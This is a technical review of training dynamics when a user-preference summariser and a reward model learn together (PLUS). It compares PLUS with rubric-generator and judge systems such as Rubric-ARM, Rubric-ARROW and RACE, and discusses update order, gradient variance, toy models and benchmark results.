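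This part of the experiment shows that a summariser can't learn much from a reward model that hasn't learned the task, but it doesn't show that the reward model has to keep learning while the summariser does.

### The missing comparison

The experiment that would separate these two claims has three steps:

1. Train a reward model on summaries from the untrained summariser.
2. Freeze that reward model and train the summariser against it.
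3. Freeze the new summariser and train a fresh reward model on its summaries.

Nam and colleagues report only the first of the three steps, which gave 59.9% on P2. In discussing limitations, they suggest training the models separately before joint training, so they may have had something similar in mind. Training each model in turn would be enough on P2 if the third step reached 69%, but if it reached only 62%, say, the loop would account for most of the improvement.

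Either result is plausible. A reward model trained on summaries from an untrained summariser gained only 1.8 points of accuracy from them, so its scores might hardly change when a summary improves. The summariser would then get a weak, noisy signal. When both models are trained in a loop, the reward model relies more on the summaries as they become more informative, so the signal gets stronger.

On the other hand, the reward model starts out as a language model, so it already encodes some of the meaning of "honest". A little training on vague summaries might teach it to connect a stated preference for honesty with an honest response. It could then reward the summariser for stating that preference, even if the untrained summariser had rarely done so. A second pass through the three steps could recover some of what the first one missed. A loop is a series of very short passes, so the practical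 question is how many are needed.

Another useful experiment would keep the finished PLUS summariser and train a new reward model from scratch on its summaries. An accuracy near 69% would show that another reward model can learn to use the information in the summaries. A much lower accuracy would suggest that part of the gain depends on how the original two models adapted to each other during training.

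Any of these comparisons should also give each method the same amount of training. Nam and colleagues found that the oracle models did better on UltraFeedback when they were trained on the data for more than one pass. If PLUS had more passes than the reward model that read untrained summaries, the extra training could explain some of its lead.

### Training only the summariser, with a capable reader

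Work on related tasks shows that training only the summariser can succeed when the frozen model that uses the summaries already performs its task well. In the clearest example, RLPF, Wu and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Nano-2 to summarise up to 50 of a user's past activities to help a much larger frozen model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, predict the user's next choices.

Averaged over three datasets, a frozen model's predictions were 13.4% more accurate with the trained summaries than with summaries from the same summariser before training. This gain is relative, so it would raise an accuracy of 50% to 56.7%. Predictions from the trained summaries were also 12.4% more accurate than predictions from the full history, even though the summaries were 73.8% shorter.

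The kind of reward also mattered. Wu and colleagues trained another summariser with grades from Gemini 1.0 Pro for coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, and RLPF beat it by 22% on average. RLPF's lead over the untrained model was smaller, so training for general quality seems to have made the summaries somewhat less useful for prediction than no training. This agrees with the result for GPT-4o on P2, where better writing didn't make the summary more useful.

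Another advantage of a frozen general-purpose model is that the summaries have to make sense to a model that never adapted to them. Wu and colleagues tested their summaries on 19 combinations of task and dataset that weren't used in training, and the summaries beat the untrained model's in 16. For example, a summariser trained on book purchases raised accuracy at predicting CD purchases from 39.7% to 57.3%. The three exceptions were predicting users' ages, predicting ratings of local businesses and, by a very small margin, writing book reviews. Training the model that makes the predictions can make it much less flexible. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 1.0 Pro directly on the original prediction task, it reached 94% accuracy there but failed completely on the other tasks.

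RLPF also trained for much longer than PLUS. It ran for 15,000 steps of 64 examples each, nearly a million in total, while one pass through the P2 training data gives PLUS about 10,000. The longer training could explain some of the difference between RLPF's success and the static reward models' failure, although a longer run wouldn't have improved those reward models.

Berthon and van der Schaar (2025), in *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling*, applied a similar design to education. One language model, the summariser, reads a student's past answers and writes a summary of what the student knows. Another, the reader, sees only the summary and predicts whether the student will answer a new question correctly. The summariser trains with GRPO, and its reward depends on the accuracy of the reader's predictions, with further terms for the summary's length and structure.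 The reader can also train, by supervised learning on finished summaries. In the paper's examples, the two kinds of training happen separately. A 12-billion-parameter summariser learned with a frozen 27-billion-parameter reader, and a 12-billion-parameter reader learned from summaries by GPT-5.

Berthon and van der Schaar chose this design after measuring how hard each half of the task is. They simulated 2,000 students doing arithmetic, each with a known set of skills and misconceptions. Given a perfect description of a student, GPT-4o predicted the student's answers with 98% accuracy and no special training, but writing the description was harder. In one example, a student had mastered subtraction but made mistakes with negative numbers, the number six and carrying in addition. The trained summariser identified the problems with negative numbers and multiplying by six, but it missed the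 problem with carrying and described subtraction in general as a weakness.

PLUS probably does need a trained reward model, because preferences are harder to apply than facts about arithmetic. Knowing that a student "forgets to carry" largely tells you what they will write for 27 + 35, but knowing that a user "cares about honesty" doesn't tell you which of two reasonable responses counts as more honest. The reward model has to learn how the people or models who rated the responses made that judgement. Even the oracle, which reads a true statement of the user's priority and has trained on thousands of examples, gets only 68–74% of the UltraFeedback pairs right. Frozen readers have succeeded elsewhere, though, so it is quite possible that most of the training could happen before the summariser starts to learn.

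## Why does each model's learning disturb the other's?

The summariser and the reward model in PLUS disturb each other's learning because of the approximations that make training practical. Each learns from small samples, takes steps of finite size and relies on estimates that the other's latest update has made slightly wrong. Both models lower the same loss, so in principle a change by one that improves the predictions should help the other too.

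### What the shared loss guarantees

Consider an ideal version of the loop, in which each update finds the best possible weights for one model while the other stays fixed. Write L(θ, φ) for the loss when the summariser has weights θ and the reward model has weights φ. Updating the summariser can't raise the loss, because keeping the old weights is always an option. The same is true of the reward model, so

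L(θ₁, φ₁) ≤ L(θ₁, φ₀) ≤ L(θ₀, φ₀)

The loss never rises from one update to the next and can't go below zero, so it must settle at some value, though not necessarily the lowest possible one. Progress stops when neither model can lower the loss alone, even if changing both together would lower it.

This argument still holds with a KL penalty. The summariser then minimises L + β·KL, where β is the KL coefficient and the KL term depends only on the summariser's weights. A reward model update doesn't change that term, so it lowers the total by the same amount as it lowers L. The total therefore never rises. L can rise during a summariser update if moving back towards the original model lowers β·KL by more than it raises L.

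A similar result holds when both models take small gradient steps at the same time. *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues, 2018) describes "potential games", in which simultaneous gradient descent by all players is equivalent to gradient descent on a single function. The simplest case is two models with the same loss. They end up at a local minimum or at a saddle point, which is a minimum in some directions and a maximum in others. This remains true when their learning rates differ, because each model's steps still reduce the shared loss. The 18-fold difference between the learning rates in PLUS is therefore not a problem in itself.

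In PLUS, Nam and colleagues depart slightly from the shared loss by clipping the summariser's reward to the range from −10 to 10. The reward is never positive, so only the lower limit has any effect. If the reward model scores the wrong response more than about 10 points higher than the right one, a summary that slightly reduces the error earns no extra reward. Margins that large should be rare.

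### How adversarial training differs

Many of the best-known examples of unstable joint training come from generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, a generator produces fake data, such as images, and a discriminator learns to tell it from real data. The generator does better when the discriminator does worse, so the argument above doesn't apply to GANs.

*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) reduces the problem to two numbers. All the real data sit at 0, and the generator puts all its output at θ. The discriminator is a straight line through the origin with slope ψ. Apart from a constant, the objective is log sigmoid(ψθ), which the discriminator is trained to raise and the generator is trained to lower.

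The only equilibrium is at θ = ψ = 0, and the pair never reaches it. With infinitely small steps, θ² + ψ² stays constant, so the two numbers circle the equilibrium forever. With simultaneous steps of any finite size, they spiral outwards. From (1, 1), for example, one step of size 1 takes the pair to about (0.73, 1.27), and its distance from the equilibrium grows from 1.41 to 1.46. With alternating steps, the pair moves in stable cycles.

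PLUS also uses the log sigmoid function, but both models are trained to raise it. Balduzzi and colleagues split the effect of a change in one model's parameters on the other's gradient into a symmetric part, which behaves like ordinary descent, and an antisymmetric part, which produces rotation. The antisymmetric part is zero when the models share a loss, so one should not expect PLUS to show the persistent cycling seen in GANs, at least while the steps are small.

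### Where the guarantee breaks down

Each update uses at most 256 preference pairs. If the loss fell by 0.1 over the 39 rounds of one pass through UltraFeedback-P2, the average improvement would be about 0.003 per round. If the losses on individual pairs had a standard deviation of 0.5, the batch average would be uncertain by about 0.03, ten times that improvement. The measured loss would then rise in nearly half of all rounds even if training were going well. The gradients come from the same small samples, so some updates make a model slightly worse for users in general, and the other model then trains on the result.

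Step size also matters because a gradient describes the loss only near the current weights, so a large step can overshoot. When both models step at once, each step is also calculated as if the other model will stay fixed.

The critic's outdated predictions add another error. Suppose the reward model has just improved on cat lovers, raising their average reward from −0.5 to −0.3, while the critic still predicts −0.5. Every summary of a cat lover then gets an extra advantage of 0.2, whether or not it mentions cats. PLUS normalises advantages across the batch, which removes a shift common to all users but not one confined to cat lovers. With GAE's λ at 1, this error would add noise but no bias. PLUS sets λ to 0.95, so a token's advantage also depends on predictions made after it, and outdated predictions can reinforce the wrong words.

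The scale of the rewards also shifts. Once the reward model is usually right, it can lower its loss by making all its scores more extreme. The table shows what happens to the summariser's rewards when every margin triples.

| Summary | Margin before | Reward before | Margin after | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific and correct | 1.50 | −0.20 | 4.50 | −0.01 |
| Vague but helpful | 0.75 | −0.39 | 2.25 | −0.10 |
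| Wrong | −1.50 | −1.70 | −4.50 | −4.51 |

The summaries and their ranking are the same, but the summariser's incentives have changed. The specific summary's lead over the vague one has halved and its lead over the wrong one has tripled, so avoiding errors now matters far more than adding detail. Normalising the advantages keeps the overall size of the update steady, but it doesn't restore the balance between the two gaps. The KL coefficient stays the same, so the penalty's weight relative to these gaps also changes.

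Finally, the guarantee covers only the training loss. The two models can keep lowering that loss by overfitting, as they may have done on PRISM, while their predictions for new users get worse.

### A toy model

The following illustration isn't a simulation of PLUS, but it shows what can happen even without noise. There are two equally common types of user, u = +1 and u = −1, who always want opposite things. The writer sends the message a·u, a single number. The reader multiplies the message by b to get its lead for the response that type +1 prefers. The margin in favour of the user's actual choice is then a·b for both types, and the loss is

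L = log(1 + exp(−ab))

If a is 0, the message contains no information about the user. If b is 0, the reader ignores the message. Prediction is good when a and b have the same sign and are far from zero. A gradient step of size 1 adds b·sigmoid(−ab) to a and a·sigmoid(−ab) to b. Here are four starting points, with both models updated at the same time:

| Start (a, b) | After one step | Eventual result |
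|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | No change, with the loss stuck at 0.693 |
| (0.1, −0.1) | (0.05, −0.05) | Moves towards (0, 0) |
| (0.1, −0.3) | (−0.05, −0.25) | Both become strongly negative, and the loss approaches 0 |
| (0.3, 0.1) | (0.35, 0.25) | Both become strongly positive, and the loss approaches 0 |

At (0, 0), neither model has a gradient. Changing the message has no effect if the reader ignores it, and changing how the reader uses the message has no effect if the message is empty. Learning continues if only one model is at zero. For example, if a is 0 but b isn't, the writer still has a gradient, and its first step puts information into the message.

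From (0.1, −0.1), training moves the pair to this dead point. The reader interprets the message backwards, so the writer can reduce the damage by sending a weaker message, and the reader can reduce it by relying on the message less. Each step lowers the loss, from 0.698 towards 0.693, but together the steps remove the communication. The dead point is a saddle, so the pair reaches it only from an exact balance. If the writer steps first and the reader responds to the new message, the same start leads to a working code with both numbers negative. Noise would also eventually break this balance. The practical danger is slow training, since both gradients are tiny near the saddle.

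At the starting point (0.1, −0.3), the reader's backwards interpretation is stronger than the writer's code. The writer's number changes sign after one step, so the message that used to mean type +1 now means type −1, as the reader already interpreted it. After six steps, both numbers are close to −0.98 and the loss is 0.32, which does not show that the code has reversed.

The last two rows of the table end equally well because L depends only on the product ab. The pairs (a, b) and (−a, −b) always have the same loss, so the loss doesn't determine what a message means. The meaning depends on where training starts and how fast each model changes. If training started at (0.1, −0.3) and the reader's steps were 18 times the size of the writer's, the writer would keep its original code and the reader would change sign after eight steps.

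The toy exaggerates the danger. Pretrained language models already share a language, so the summariser and the reward model begin with roughly the same meaning for a phrase like "prefers cats". In the toy, that is like starting at (1, 1), where the loss is 0.313. Small downhill steps can't take the pair from there to the reversed code, because they would have to pass through a point where a or b is zero and the loss is higher, at 0.693.

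But the shared language doesn't cover everything. An untrained output layer can begin by giving better responses lower scores, as may have happened with the static 3B model, even if the layers below it interpret the summary correctly. Some distinctions also have no settled wording, such as the difference between "honest" and "truthful" in UltraFeedback-P4, so the two models may start with much less shared understanding of them.

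The toy also reduces text to a single number. A real summary can describe several preferences at once, so the models can agree about one phrase and disagree about another. The toy's writer has an exact gradient, whereas a real summariser has only a noisy estimate from sampled text.

### When independent learners miscoordinate

Research on cooperative multi-agent learning has studied the same problem in games where all the players share a reward. In *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021) give an example that closely resembles the toy. Two agents each pick a random number around an average they can adjust, and their shared reward is the product of the two numbers. The averages start at −0.25 and 0.25, and a KL limit prevents each from moving by more than 1 in a single update.

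If each agent moves as far as it can while assuming the other stays put, the first goes up to 0.75 and the second goes down to −0.75. The expected reward falls from −0.06 to −0.56, although either move alone would have raised it. If they take turns, the first again moves to 0.75, but the second can now raise the reward by going up, so it moves to 1.25. The expected reward rises to 0.94.

The toy's gradient steps don't overshoot like this, because they shrink as the numbers approach zero. Many optimisers behave more like Kuba and colleagues' agents. Adam, the optimiser in PLUS, can turn a small gradient into a full-sized step. With fixed steps of 0.3, the toy would jump from (0.1, −0.1) to (−0.2, 0.2) and back indefinitely. So simultaneous updates can cycle even when the models share a loss, but the cause is the step size, not conflicting objectives. Taking smaller steps or updating the models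 in turn would stop the cycling.

*Coordinating Fully-Cooperative Agents Using Hierarchical Learning Anticipation* (2023) analyses a game in which two agents each choose between two actions and do well only if they match. Agents that anticipate each other's learning can settle on mismatched actions if the penalty for a mismatch is large enough, because each predicts that the other is about to switch and therefore stays where it is. Agents that follow their own gradients never settle on a mismatch, however large the penalty. This result covers only one small game, but it is evidence that predicting how another learner will change doesn't always help.

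Matching isn't enough if some matches are better than others. *Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the Climb Game, in which one action gives the highest reward if everyone chooses it and nothing if only some do. The other actions are safer, giving smaller rewards without needing precise coordination. With two players, the best action gives a reward of 2 if both choose it, and the safe actions give 1 if neither player chooses the best one. A player whose partner chooses the best action less than a third of the time gets a higher average reward by choosing a safe action. Both players can therefore learn to avoid the best action. A specific summary may have the same problem, since it is worth writing only if the reward model can use it, and this is one way interlocking can begin.

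Old data make coordination harder. *Coordination Failure in Cooperative Offline MARL* (Tilbury, Formanek and colleagues, 2024) studies the product game with agents that respond to their partner's recorded actions instead of its current ones. In one fixed dataset, the first agent's actions averaged −0.02 and the second's 0.04. Whatever their current policies, the first agent kept increasing its number because the second's average was positive, and the second kept decreasing its own because the first's was negative. The pair headed for low rewards from all three starting points tested.

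When the agents kept collecting new data, they eventually reached high rewards, though less directly when more old data remained in the mix. This is encouraging for PLUS because its summariser writes new summaries every round. Even if the reward model trains on summaries written just before the summariser's update, its data are only one update old.

Taking turns doesn't fully solve the problem if the agents reuse one batch of data. *Order Matters* (2023) warns that one agent's update may then cancel some of the improvement from earlier updates. In a team of language models, each update changes the text that the other models receive, so data collected at the start of a round become less accurate with every turn. *TeamTR* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound on the team's improvement that subtracts a penalty for these changes. The penalty grows with the square of the number of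 models if they reuse old data, but only in proportion to the number if they collect new data after each update.

If each model may change by the same amount, the bound for a pair subtracts three units of penalty with old data and two with new data. For a team of five, it subtracts 15 and five. These worst-case bounds don't predict how much performance a particular system will lose, but the small difference for a pair suggests that reusing summaries within a round is a modest risk for PLUS.

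### Experience with several language models

In *Dr. MAS*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give the clearest recent report of joint training going wrong. They trained a team of three agents to answer questions by searching for information. A verifier decides whether the team needs more evidence, a search agent looks for it, and an answer agent writes the reply. In some runs one language model played all three roles, and in others each role had its own model. The table shows average accuracy on seven sets of questions, with 16 attempts at each question.

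| Size of each model | One agent, GRPO | Three roles, one model, GRPO | Three models, GRPO | Three models, separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 32.5 | 34.8 | 34.5 | 36.9 |
| 7 billion parameters | 42.1 | 41.5 | 28.0 | 43.8 |

With three separate 7-billion-parameter models, ordinary GRPO did much worse than training a single agent. The team of models learned to stop using the search agent. This kind of failure can sustain itself because an unused agent gets no data to learn from.

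Feng and colleagues trace the problem to GRPO's group baseline, which can suit an agent badly if it takes part mainly in the attempts that fail. Suppose that a team makes ten attempts at a question and fails once, and that it uses the search agent in only two attempts, one of which is the failure. The group's average reward is 0.9 with a variance of 0.09, while the search agent's average is 0.5 with a variance of 0.25. According to their formula, the typical squared size of the search agent's gradient is multiplied by about

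(0.25 + (0.5 − 0.9)²) / 0.09 = 4.6

If GRPO used the search agent's own average and variance, the factor would be 1. Normalising each agent's rewards separately removed most of the sudden jumps in gradient size and raised the 7-billion-parameter team's accuracy from 28.0% to 43.8%.

However, the collapse was an exception. With 3-billion-parameter models, the separate search agents did about as well as the shared one, despite large jumps in their gradients. In a mathematics experiment, where one agent proposed solutions and another checked them, separate models did slightly better than a shared model at both sizes tested. The specific cause of the collapse can't arise in PLUS, because no second agent shares the summariser's baseline. It could arise in rubric systems, where both models learn from rewards, but only if they share a baseline.

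Experiments by Xie and colleagues also suggest that managing these interactions helps. The researchers trained teams of models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics and logic problems, collecting new data after every update and limiting how much each model could change. This method beat training a single agent and simpler ways of training the models in turn by 7.1% on average.

Other teams have trained interacting models for longer without a breakdown. *Multi-Agent Evolve* (2025) notes that earlier methods often suffered from instability and collapse, but reports that its own system of three interacting roles improved over more than 250 training steps. It contrasts this with an earlier system, whose reported improvement lasted 45 steps for the model solving problems and 15 for the model setting them. The length of a successful run is only a rough guide to stability, since the earlier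 system's developers may have chosen to stop sooner.

A second model can even make training more stable. In *Co-RL* (2026), language models learn to reason without correct answers by using each other's answers as labels. With all four base models tested, the rewards stayed informative and the answers stayed fairly steady in length, whereas several methods in which a model rewards itself became unstable. In a test with models that also process images, the two agents never fully agreed, and the labels they exchanged became more accurate. A partner probably helps because it makes different mistakes, whereas a model learning from itself reinforces its own. PLUS has a stronger safeguard against reinforcing mistakes because its reward model learns from users' actual choices.

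There is little direct evidence that PLUS is unstable. Nam and colleagues warn that the method may be sensitive to settings such as the learning rates, and they mention instability and under-convergence (stopping before the models have learned all they can) as possible problems. They don't describe a run in which either happened. However, their runs were too short to show much about what would happen if the two models kept learning from each other for many hundreds of rounds.

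## In what order and how fast should the two models be updated?

One way to stop the two models from disturbing each other is to update only one at a time. PLUS switches between its models within every batch, whereas several rubric systems freeze one model for a whole phase of training. The rubric systems' results support giving both models a warm start and weakly favour training the judge before the rubric generator. They don't show whether alternating works better than updating both models at once, because none of the developers reports trying both on the same system.

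### Rubric-ARM

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* argues in the most detail for alternating updates. Its system, Rubric-ARM, consists of a rubric generator and a judge, both built from the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B. The judge checks two responses against every criterion in the rubric and names a winner.

Both models first learn to imitate synthetic rubrics and judgements. They then go through three rounds of GRPO, each on a separate third of the preference data:

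1. The generator writes one rubric for each prompt, and the system stores (caches) it.
2. The judge trains while the generator stays frozen. It writes seven judgements for each pair of responses, all using the stored rubric. A judgement earns a reward for picking the preferred response and a further one for following the required format, which includes addressing every criterion.
3. The generator trains while the judge stays frozen. It writes six rubrics for each prompt, and the judge gives one verdict with each. A rubric earns 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

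Caching saves computation. It also means that the seven judgements of a pair differ only because of the judge, which makes it easier to tell good judging from bad. But the judge practises with only one rubric for each prompt, and that rubric may be poor.

The two models have the same learning rate, 10⁻⁶, so only the phases separate their learning.

### Rubrics as missing data

The developers interpret this procedure as a generalised form of expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard method for fitting a model when some of the data is missing. Here the rubric is missing, because the data record which response was chosen but not the criteria for choosing it.

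EM alternates between two steps. The E-step estimates how likely each possible rubric is, given the recorded choice and the current judge. The M-step adjusts the judge to make the recorded choices more likely under those rubrics. In Rubric-ARM, training the generator corresponds to the E-step and training the judge to the M-step. In generalised EM, each step only has to improve the objective, not maximise it.

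The analogy is loose. Suppose that the generator writes "is accurate" and "has a warm tone" equally often for some prompt, and that the judge picks the preferred response 90% of the time with the first rubric and 60% with the second. An exact E-step would give the rubrics probabilities in proportion to these figures:

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60% for "is accurate", and 40% for "has a warm tone"

GRPO keeps moving probability past that point towards the rubric with the higher average reward, and only the KL penalty limits this. With Rubric-ARM's coefficient of 0.001, the best policy would write "is accurate" practically every time. The generator therefore tends towards a single rubric, while EM would keep both. The generator also writes its rubric from the prompt alone, whereas an exact E-step would use the two responses and the label as well.

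The guarantee for the shared loss in PLUS carries over, with the same limits. If the updates were exact, neither phase could lower the judge's accuracy. The format reward is a small exception because it counts only in the judge's phase.

### The variance argument

The developers train the judge first because its gradient is, by their analysis, less noisy than the generator's. Let p be the probability that the judge is correct with a given rubric, and let u be the gradient of the log-probability of the model's output. The policy gradient for one sample is the reward times u.

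With a fixed rubric, the judge is correct with probability p and its gradient is then u. Otherwise the reward is 0, and so is the gradient. The average gradient is p·u and the average squared length is p·‖u‖², so the variance is

p·‖u‖² − p²·‖u‖² = p(1 − p)·‖u‖²

The generator's gradient has this kind of noise too, but it also varies because each sample uses a different rubric:

average of p(r)(1 − p(r))·‖u(r)‖² + variance of p(r)·u(r) across rubrics

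Suppose every gradient in the previous example with two rubrics has length 1. The generator's two gradients are then +1 and −1, because making one rubric more likely makes the other less likely.

| Source of variance | Judge, with fixed rubrics | Generator |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in the verdict | (0.09 + 0.24) / 2 = 0.165 | 0.165 |
| Differences between rubrics | Left out | 0.5625 |
| Total | 0.165 | 0.7275 |

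The generator's variance is more than four times the judge's. The developers prove that the generator's variance is larger whenever its gradients are long enough relative to the judge's, which in this example means at least 64% as long.

The proof is correct under that assumption, but it only weakly supports the training order. It compares the gradients of two different sets of weights, and a noisier gradient for the generator doesn't by itself mean that the judge should be trained first. The developers also assume the size of the gradients. They argue that the two models write texts of similar length with the same vocabulary, but they report no measurements, and their settings allow the judge twice as many tokens as the generator.

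The comparison also leaves out the judge's variance across rubrics. In the example, the missing term would be 0.02 if the judge's gradients pointed in the same direction with both rubrics, 0.29 if they were at right angles and 0.56 if they were opposite, which would make the judge's gradient exactly as noisy as the generator's. Caching holds the randomly chosen rubric constant within a group, so a misleading rubric affects every judgement in that group in the same way, and averaging the judgements doesn't remove the effect.

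The algorithm in the proof differs slightly from the one Rubric-ARM uses, because it leaves out GRPO's step of subtracting the group's average reward. With a baseline of 0.75, the average accuracy in the example, the term for differences between rubrics disappears and the generator's variance falls from 0.73 to 0.165. The judge's variance would also change, so the two would have to be compared again. In practice, the judge also gives its most likely verdict during the generator's phase instead of sampling one. If that verdict is correct with both rubrics, they earn the same reward, and the generator can't learn that one of them is more reliable.

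A better argument for training the judge first is that a good judge gives the generator a stronger signal. Suppose an early judge is correct 55% of the time with the better rubric and 50% with the worse one. The generator's average gradient is then only 0.025, and it takes about 400 samples for that average to equal one standard error. If training raises the judge's accuracy to 90% and 60%, the average gradient is 0.15 and about seven samples are enough. Training the judge first helps only if it makes the judge more sensitive to the rubric, because a judge that is 80% accurate with either rubric gives the generator nothing to learn from.

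### Reversing the order

The developers tested the order by training the generator first in each round. They also tried removing the format reward. The table shows accuracy across ten benchmarks and, separately, on one of them, Precise IF, which tests whether a judge can recognise the response that follows exact instructions.

| Version | Average of all ten | Precise IF | Average of the other nine |
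|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with prompts only | 58.9 | 21.9 | 63.0 |
| Rubric-RM (trained on examples only) | 70.1 | 34.4 | 74.1 |
| Rubric-ARM, judge first | 74.8 | 41.9 | 78.4 |
| Rubric-ARM, generator first | 72.4 | 24.4 | 77.6 |
| Rubric-ARM, no format reward | 72.6 | 25.6 | 77.8 |

Training the generator first lowered the average by 2.4 points, but about 70% of that difference comes from Precise IF. On the other nine benchmarks the average difference is 0.8 points, and training the generator first did better on four of them.

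The fall on Precise IF is hard to interpret. Removing the format reward, which has nothing to do with the order, lowered the score by almost as much. When the developers took a majority vote of five judgements, the reversed version's score rose from 24.4 to 39.4, compared with 46.2 for the standard version. So the reversed version could often find the right answer, but not consistently. The score may also vary a lot between training runs, but the developers report neither repeated runs nor intervals, so this can't be checked. Reversing the order also changes which model trains last, and that could matter as much as which one trains first.

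The effect of the warm start is much clearer. Rubric-RM, a similar pair of models trained only on examples, scored 11.2 points higher than the same base model with prompts alone. Alternating reinforcement learning added another 4.7 points, so most of the improvement came before the two models began to learn from each other.

### Rubric-ARROW

A team with many of the same members later developed Rubric-ARROW, which keeps the three rounds, the frozen phases and the stored rubrics. The main difference, according to *RUBRIC-ARROW*, is that the judge scores each response separately instead of comparing two. This makes the judge easier to use as a reward model, because it doesn't need a second response to produce a score.

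Scoring responses separately often produces ties if the judge can only answer "true" or "false" for each criterion. Rubric-ARROW instead scores each criterion as the judge's probability of "true" minus its probability of "false". Two responses that both meet a criterion can then get different scores, such as 0.9 and 0.4. The overall score is a weighted average in which explicit requirements count three times as much as general principles.

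The preference data record only which response won, so the developers had to turn that into a reward for each separate score. During its phase, the judge scores each response several times. Each score for the preferred response earns a reward if it is above the rejected response's average, and each score for the rejected response earns one if it is below the preferred response's average. Using an average reduces noise. If the true gap between the responses equals the standard deviation of a single score, comparing two single scores gives the right order 76% of the time, and comparing one score with an average of six raises that to 82%.

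In the generator's phase, a rubric earns +1 if the frozen judge gives the preferred response the higher score, and −1 otherwise. If the successful rubrics have at least five criteria on average, the shortest one earns +1.1 instead, which discourages padding.

The developers also prove that training converges within a phase. Under standard assumptions, the average squared gradient of the training objective shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of updates, so four times as many updates halve it. But the proof applies only while the other model is fixed. The objective changes when the next phase begins, so the proof doesn't rule out the two models undoing each other's progress from round to round.

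Rubric-ARROW averaged 73.1 on the ten benchmarks. It averaged 72.3 without the length bonus and 69.3 with the warm start alone. The reinforcement learning phases added 3.8 points, close to the gain in Rubric-ARM. The developers didn't test a different update order, so these results support alternating training as a whole but not any particular schedule.

### RACE

Rubric-ARM and Rubric-ARROW switch models once the current one has finished its share of the data, even if it is still improving. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes RACE, which switches when learning slows down.

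RACE trains one 8-billion-parameter model that alternates between answering prompts and writing the rubrics for scoring those answers, using the same weights for both. A separate 1.7-billion-parameter judge stays frozen throughout, so RACE doesn't train a generator and a judge together. The trained model's two roles can still interfere with each other, because better answers can make the rubrics too easy to satisfy.

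Chen and colleagues first measured this problem in a system with fixed phases, modelled on an earlier method called EvoLM. They counted the groups in which every answer had the same score, which give GRPO no training signal. The share of such groups stayed between 27% and 32% up to step 800, then rose to 44% at step 1,000. From step 500 to step 1,000, the model's average on five benchmarks rose only from 60.8 to 61.0.

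RACE uses two triggers to decide when to switch:

- **From answering to rubric writing.** The system counts the groups in which the scores are high and almost identical, with a standard deviation of at most 0.06. It switches when a running average of their share reaches 40%.
- **From rubric writing to answering.** The system compares the average rubric reward over the last five steps with that over the five before. It switches back when the gain is 0.005 or less.

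These thresholds are only starting values. RACE adjusts them to bring the answering phases towards 25 steps and the rubric-writing phases towards 12. In the main run, the answering phases averaged 27 steps in the first half of training and 21 in the second, which suggests that the rubrics became too easy sooner as the answers improved.

RACE also sorts the groups of answers and trains on those with useful differences in score. If the scores are nearly identical because the answers are too, it skips the group. If the answers differ but the scores don't, it treats the rubric as the problem and saves the highest- and lowest-scoring answers for the next rubric phase, where a new rubric gets a higher reward if it separates the two more clearly.

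This reward has a weakness that PLUS and Rubric-ARM don't share. The old rubric determines which saved answer counts as better, and no human label can correct that ranking. If the ranking is wrong, a new rubric would be rewarded for making the same mistake more confidently.

The table shows how well the model answered prompts on eight benchmarks, and how well its rubrics helped the frozen judge on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models.

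| Version | Answers | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Full RACE | 73.0 | 49.2 |
| Thresholds that never adjust | 72.1 | 47.1 |
| Random phase lengths | 71.4 | 45.3 |
| Fixed phases, 50/50 | 71.3 | 44.3 |
| Training on all groups of answers | 70.8 | 48.7 |
| Random examples for rubric training | 71.4 | 47.9 |

Replacing the triggers with fixed phases lowered the rubric score by 4.9 points, the largest fall in the table. But the fixed phases were presumably 50 steps each, as in EvoLM, while RACE's triggered phases lasted about 25 steps for answering and 12 for rubric writing. Chen and colleagues don't report a fixed schedule with these shorter phases, which would show whether the triggers help apart from shortening the phases.

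Phase length seems to matter. When Chen and colleagues lowered the targets to 10 and 5 steps, the score for answers fell to 71.4, so much longer and much shorter phases both did worse than the default. However, nearly half of the fall with shorter phases came from one of the eight benchmarks. RACE's results come from three training runs, but without intervals it is hard to judge a difference of one or two points.

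RACE's triggers could be adapted for PLUS. A developer could sample several summaries of each user and stop training the summariser when the summaries of the same user all earn nearly the same reward. The developer would still have to check whether this happened because the summaries are already good or because they have little effect on the reward model's output.

### Has anyone tested simultaneous updates?

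The four systems differ widely in how often they switch:

| System | What learns | When it switches |
|---|---|---|
| PLUS | Summariser and reward model | Within every batch |
| Rubric-ARM | Rubric generator and judge | After one pass through a third of the data |
| Rubric-ARROW | Rubric generator and judge | After training on that round's share of the data |
| RACE | One model that writes answers and rubrics (the judge is frozen) | When scores become too similar or rubric gains level off |

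Rubric-ARM states that simultaneous updates make training unstable, but it doesn't report trying them. Neither does Rubric-ARROW or RACE. A proper test would keep the models, data and number of updates the same and change only the schedule.

The nearest comparison comes from Chen and colleagues, who tested RLCER, a method that trains one model to reason and write rubrics at the same time. Its answers averaged 68.6, compared with 71.3 for EvoLM's fixed phases and 70.8 for Rubric-ARM. This is consistent with alternating being better, but RLCER also differs in how it writes and rewards rubrics, so the schedule may not be the cause.

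PLUS is weak evidence that long phases aren't always necessary, because it made large gains on UltraFeedback with updates that may be effectively simultaneous.

### Advice from the developers of PLUS

After warning about sensitivity to learning rates, Nam and colleagues suggest three possible remedies. They did not test any of them in their main experiments.

**Training for more than one epoch**, or pass through the data, would help if the models stop before they have learned all they can. Nam and colleagues note that the developers of VPL, the vector method, saw a benefit. More epochs wouldn't address instability, because the two models would disturb each other for longer. As Nam and colleagues mention, they also increase the risk of overfitting, which may already affect PLUS on PRISM.

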